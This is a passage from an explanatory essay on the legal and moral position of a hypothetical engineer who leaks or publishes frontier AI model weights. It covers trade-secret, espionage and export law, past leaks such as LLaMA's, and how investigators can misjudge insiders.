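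**The engineer is paid.** Payment makes a theft charge much easier, because the required economic benefit can be her own. Payment from a foreign official may also help show that she was acting as a foreign agent. But payment doesn't make every disclosure wrong, since the law rewards some whistleblowers. Payment is more suspicious if the recipient offered it for a particular file before she took it. Refusing payment doesn't make it right to hand over the weights.

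### Publishing the weights to everyone

Suppose she posts the weights online because she thinks no government or company should control them. People have already leaked the weights of less capable models. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA on the message board 4chan, though Meta had given them only to approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee at a customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked a version of one of Mistral's older models.

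Her employer could sue her without proving that she wanted anyone to benefit, but a criminal conviction for theft is less certain. The U.S. Department of Justice's archived manual page *18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Four* states that prosecutors can't use that section against someone who doesn't intend anyone to gain economically. She may therefore have a defence if she published the weights so that researchers could look for dangers. But if she wrote that startups should be able to build products with them, she gave prosecutors evidence that she intended others to profit.

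Economic espionage may fit better, because it covers any kind of benefit to a foreign government, and she need only know of that benefit, not intend it. She must expect foreign militaries and intelligence agencies to download a leading model. Her lawyers could point to Linwei Ding's case, where Judge Chhabria said in April 2025 that prosecutors had to prove a benefit to the Chinese government, "not solely China as a country" (quoted in Courthouse News, *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*, 2025). Knowing that Chinese companies would use the weights might therefore not be enough. No court appears to have applied the law to someone who published a secret to the whole world.

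Export law may not cover the weights once they are public. In the August 2026 text of eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology and software generally fall outside the Commerce Department's export regulations once anyone can get them without restriction, including on a website. That definition of "published" doesn't require the owner's consent. In an official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pt. 734, Supp. 1* (2011), a paper published without the clearance that a government grant required wasn't subject to export regulations, but the researcher could still face penalties under other laws.

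This argument has three gaps. The weights weren't public when she began uploading them, so a prosecutor could argue that sending them to a foreign server was already an export. The exception doesn't cover classified material, such as a model retrained on secret intelligence. And the State Department's arms-export rules, which might cover targeting software, generally require government approval for such a release.

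An upload before November 19, 2026 raises another problem, because the Biden-era control on weights was still law, though unenforced. GAO, Congress's audit office, issued a decision on the non-enforcement policy in May, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury then warned that companies could still face liability because the limitation period is five years. The rule exempted publicly available models, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, but the engineer would be relying on her own leak to claim that exemption. She could answer that Commerce had publicly promised not to enforce the rule.

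Publishing the weights has one moral advantage over giving them to a single state, because her fellow citizens get them too. But criminals and terrorists also get them, and unlike a government, they may have little to lose. The public doesn't need the weights to debate whether the model is dangerous, so the release fails Boot's condition of minimal harm. If the model can help make a biological weapon, publishing the weights could be worse than giving them to one government.

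Publishing a model does much less harm if equally capable ones are already available. The old export rule exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones for this reason, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain. Publishing such a model still wrongs the employer that paid for it, but gives strangers little they couldn't already download.

### Two ways to misjudge an insider

Investigators looking for espionage should start with who has copied restricted files, rather than with who criticises the company or has ties abroad. In an invented example, a developer has 4,000 staff, of whom 1,600 have close relatives abroad, and two of those 1,600 are stealing secrets for a foreign state. Someone who suspects everybody with relatives abroad will be right about one person in 800. If the two thieves and 1% of the innocent staff have copied restricted files to personal accounts, a search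 for the copying leaves about 42 suspects, including both thieves. Most of the 42 are innocent, so investigators still need to find out what each person copied and why.

American prosecutors have made this mistake before. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese spying, in 2022 after critics said it encouraged discrimination against Asian-Americans, according to Bloomberg News' *Chinese Chipmaker Cleared in US Criminal Trade Secrets Case*. Under the campaign, the department had accused Fujian Jinhua, a state-sponsored chipmaker, of misappropriating an American company's data. A judge acquitted the chipmaker in 2024 because prosecutors had not proved the misappropriation, and its link to the Chinese government was not enough to convict it.

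The best safeguard is dated evidence that connects a foreign government to a particular file. Investigators should also ask whether they would find the same facts suspicious if the country were Canada. Dissent is weak evidence too. An engineer who signs a petition against military work reveals her views to her employer, whereas a person planning to take secrets has good reason to avoid attention. Klaus Fuchs, for example, hid his views from his colleagues.

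Other people are too impressed by sincerity. Fuchs and Theodore Hall were probably sincere too when they helped Stalin get an atomic bomb. A colleague who hides an engineer because she seems sincere can receive ten years in prison under the U.S. Code if he has reasonable grounds to believe that she has committed or is about to commit an Espionage Act offence.

To avoid this error, a judge or colleague should look at what a recipient could do with the material, whether anyone can reverse the damage, and what the engineer did to check whether she was wrong. If she asked a sceptical colleague to review her results and removed the dangerous details, that counts for more than a moving statement after her arrest.

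The employer's or the government's account of the harm also needs checking. In 1971, Erwin Griswold argued the government's case against publishing the Pentagon Papers, warning of grave damage to national security. In 1989 he wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat from their publication. Where possible, a specialist who has the right clearance and works for neither side should assess what the disclosure enabled.
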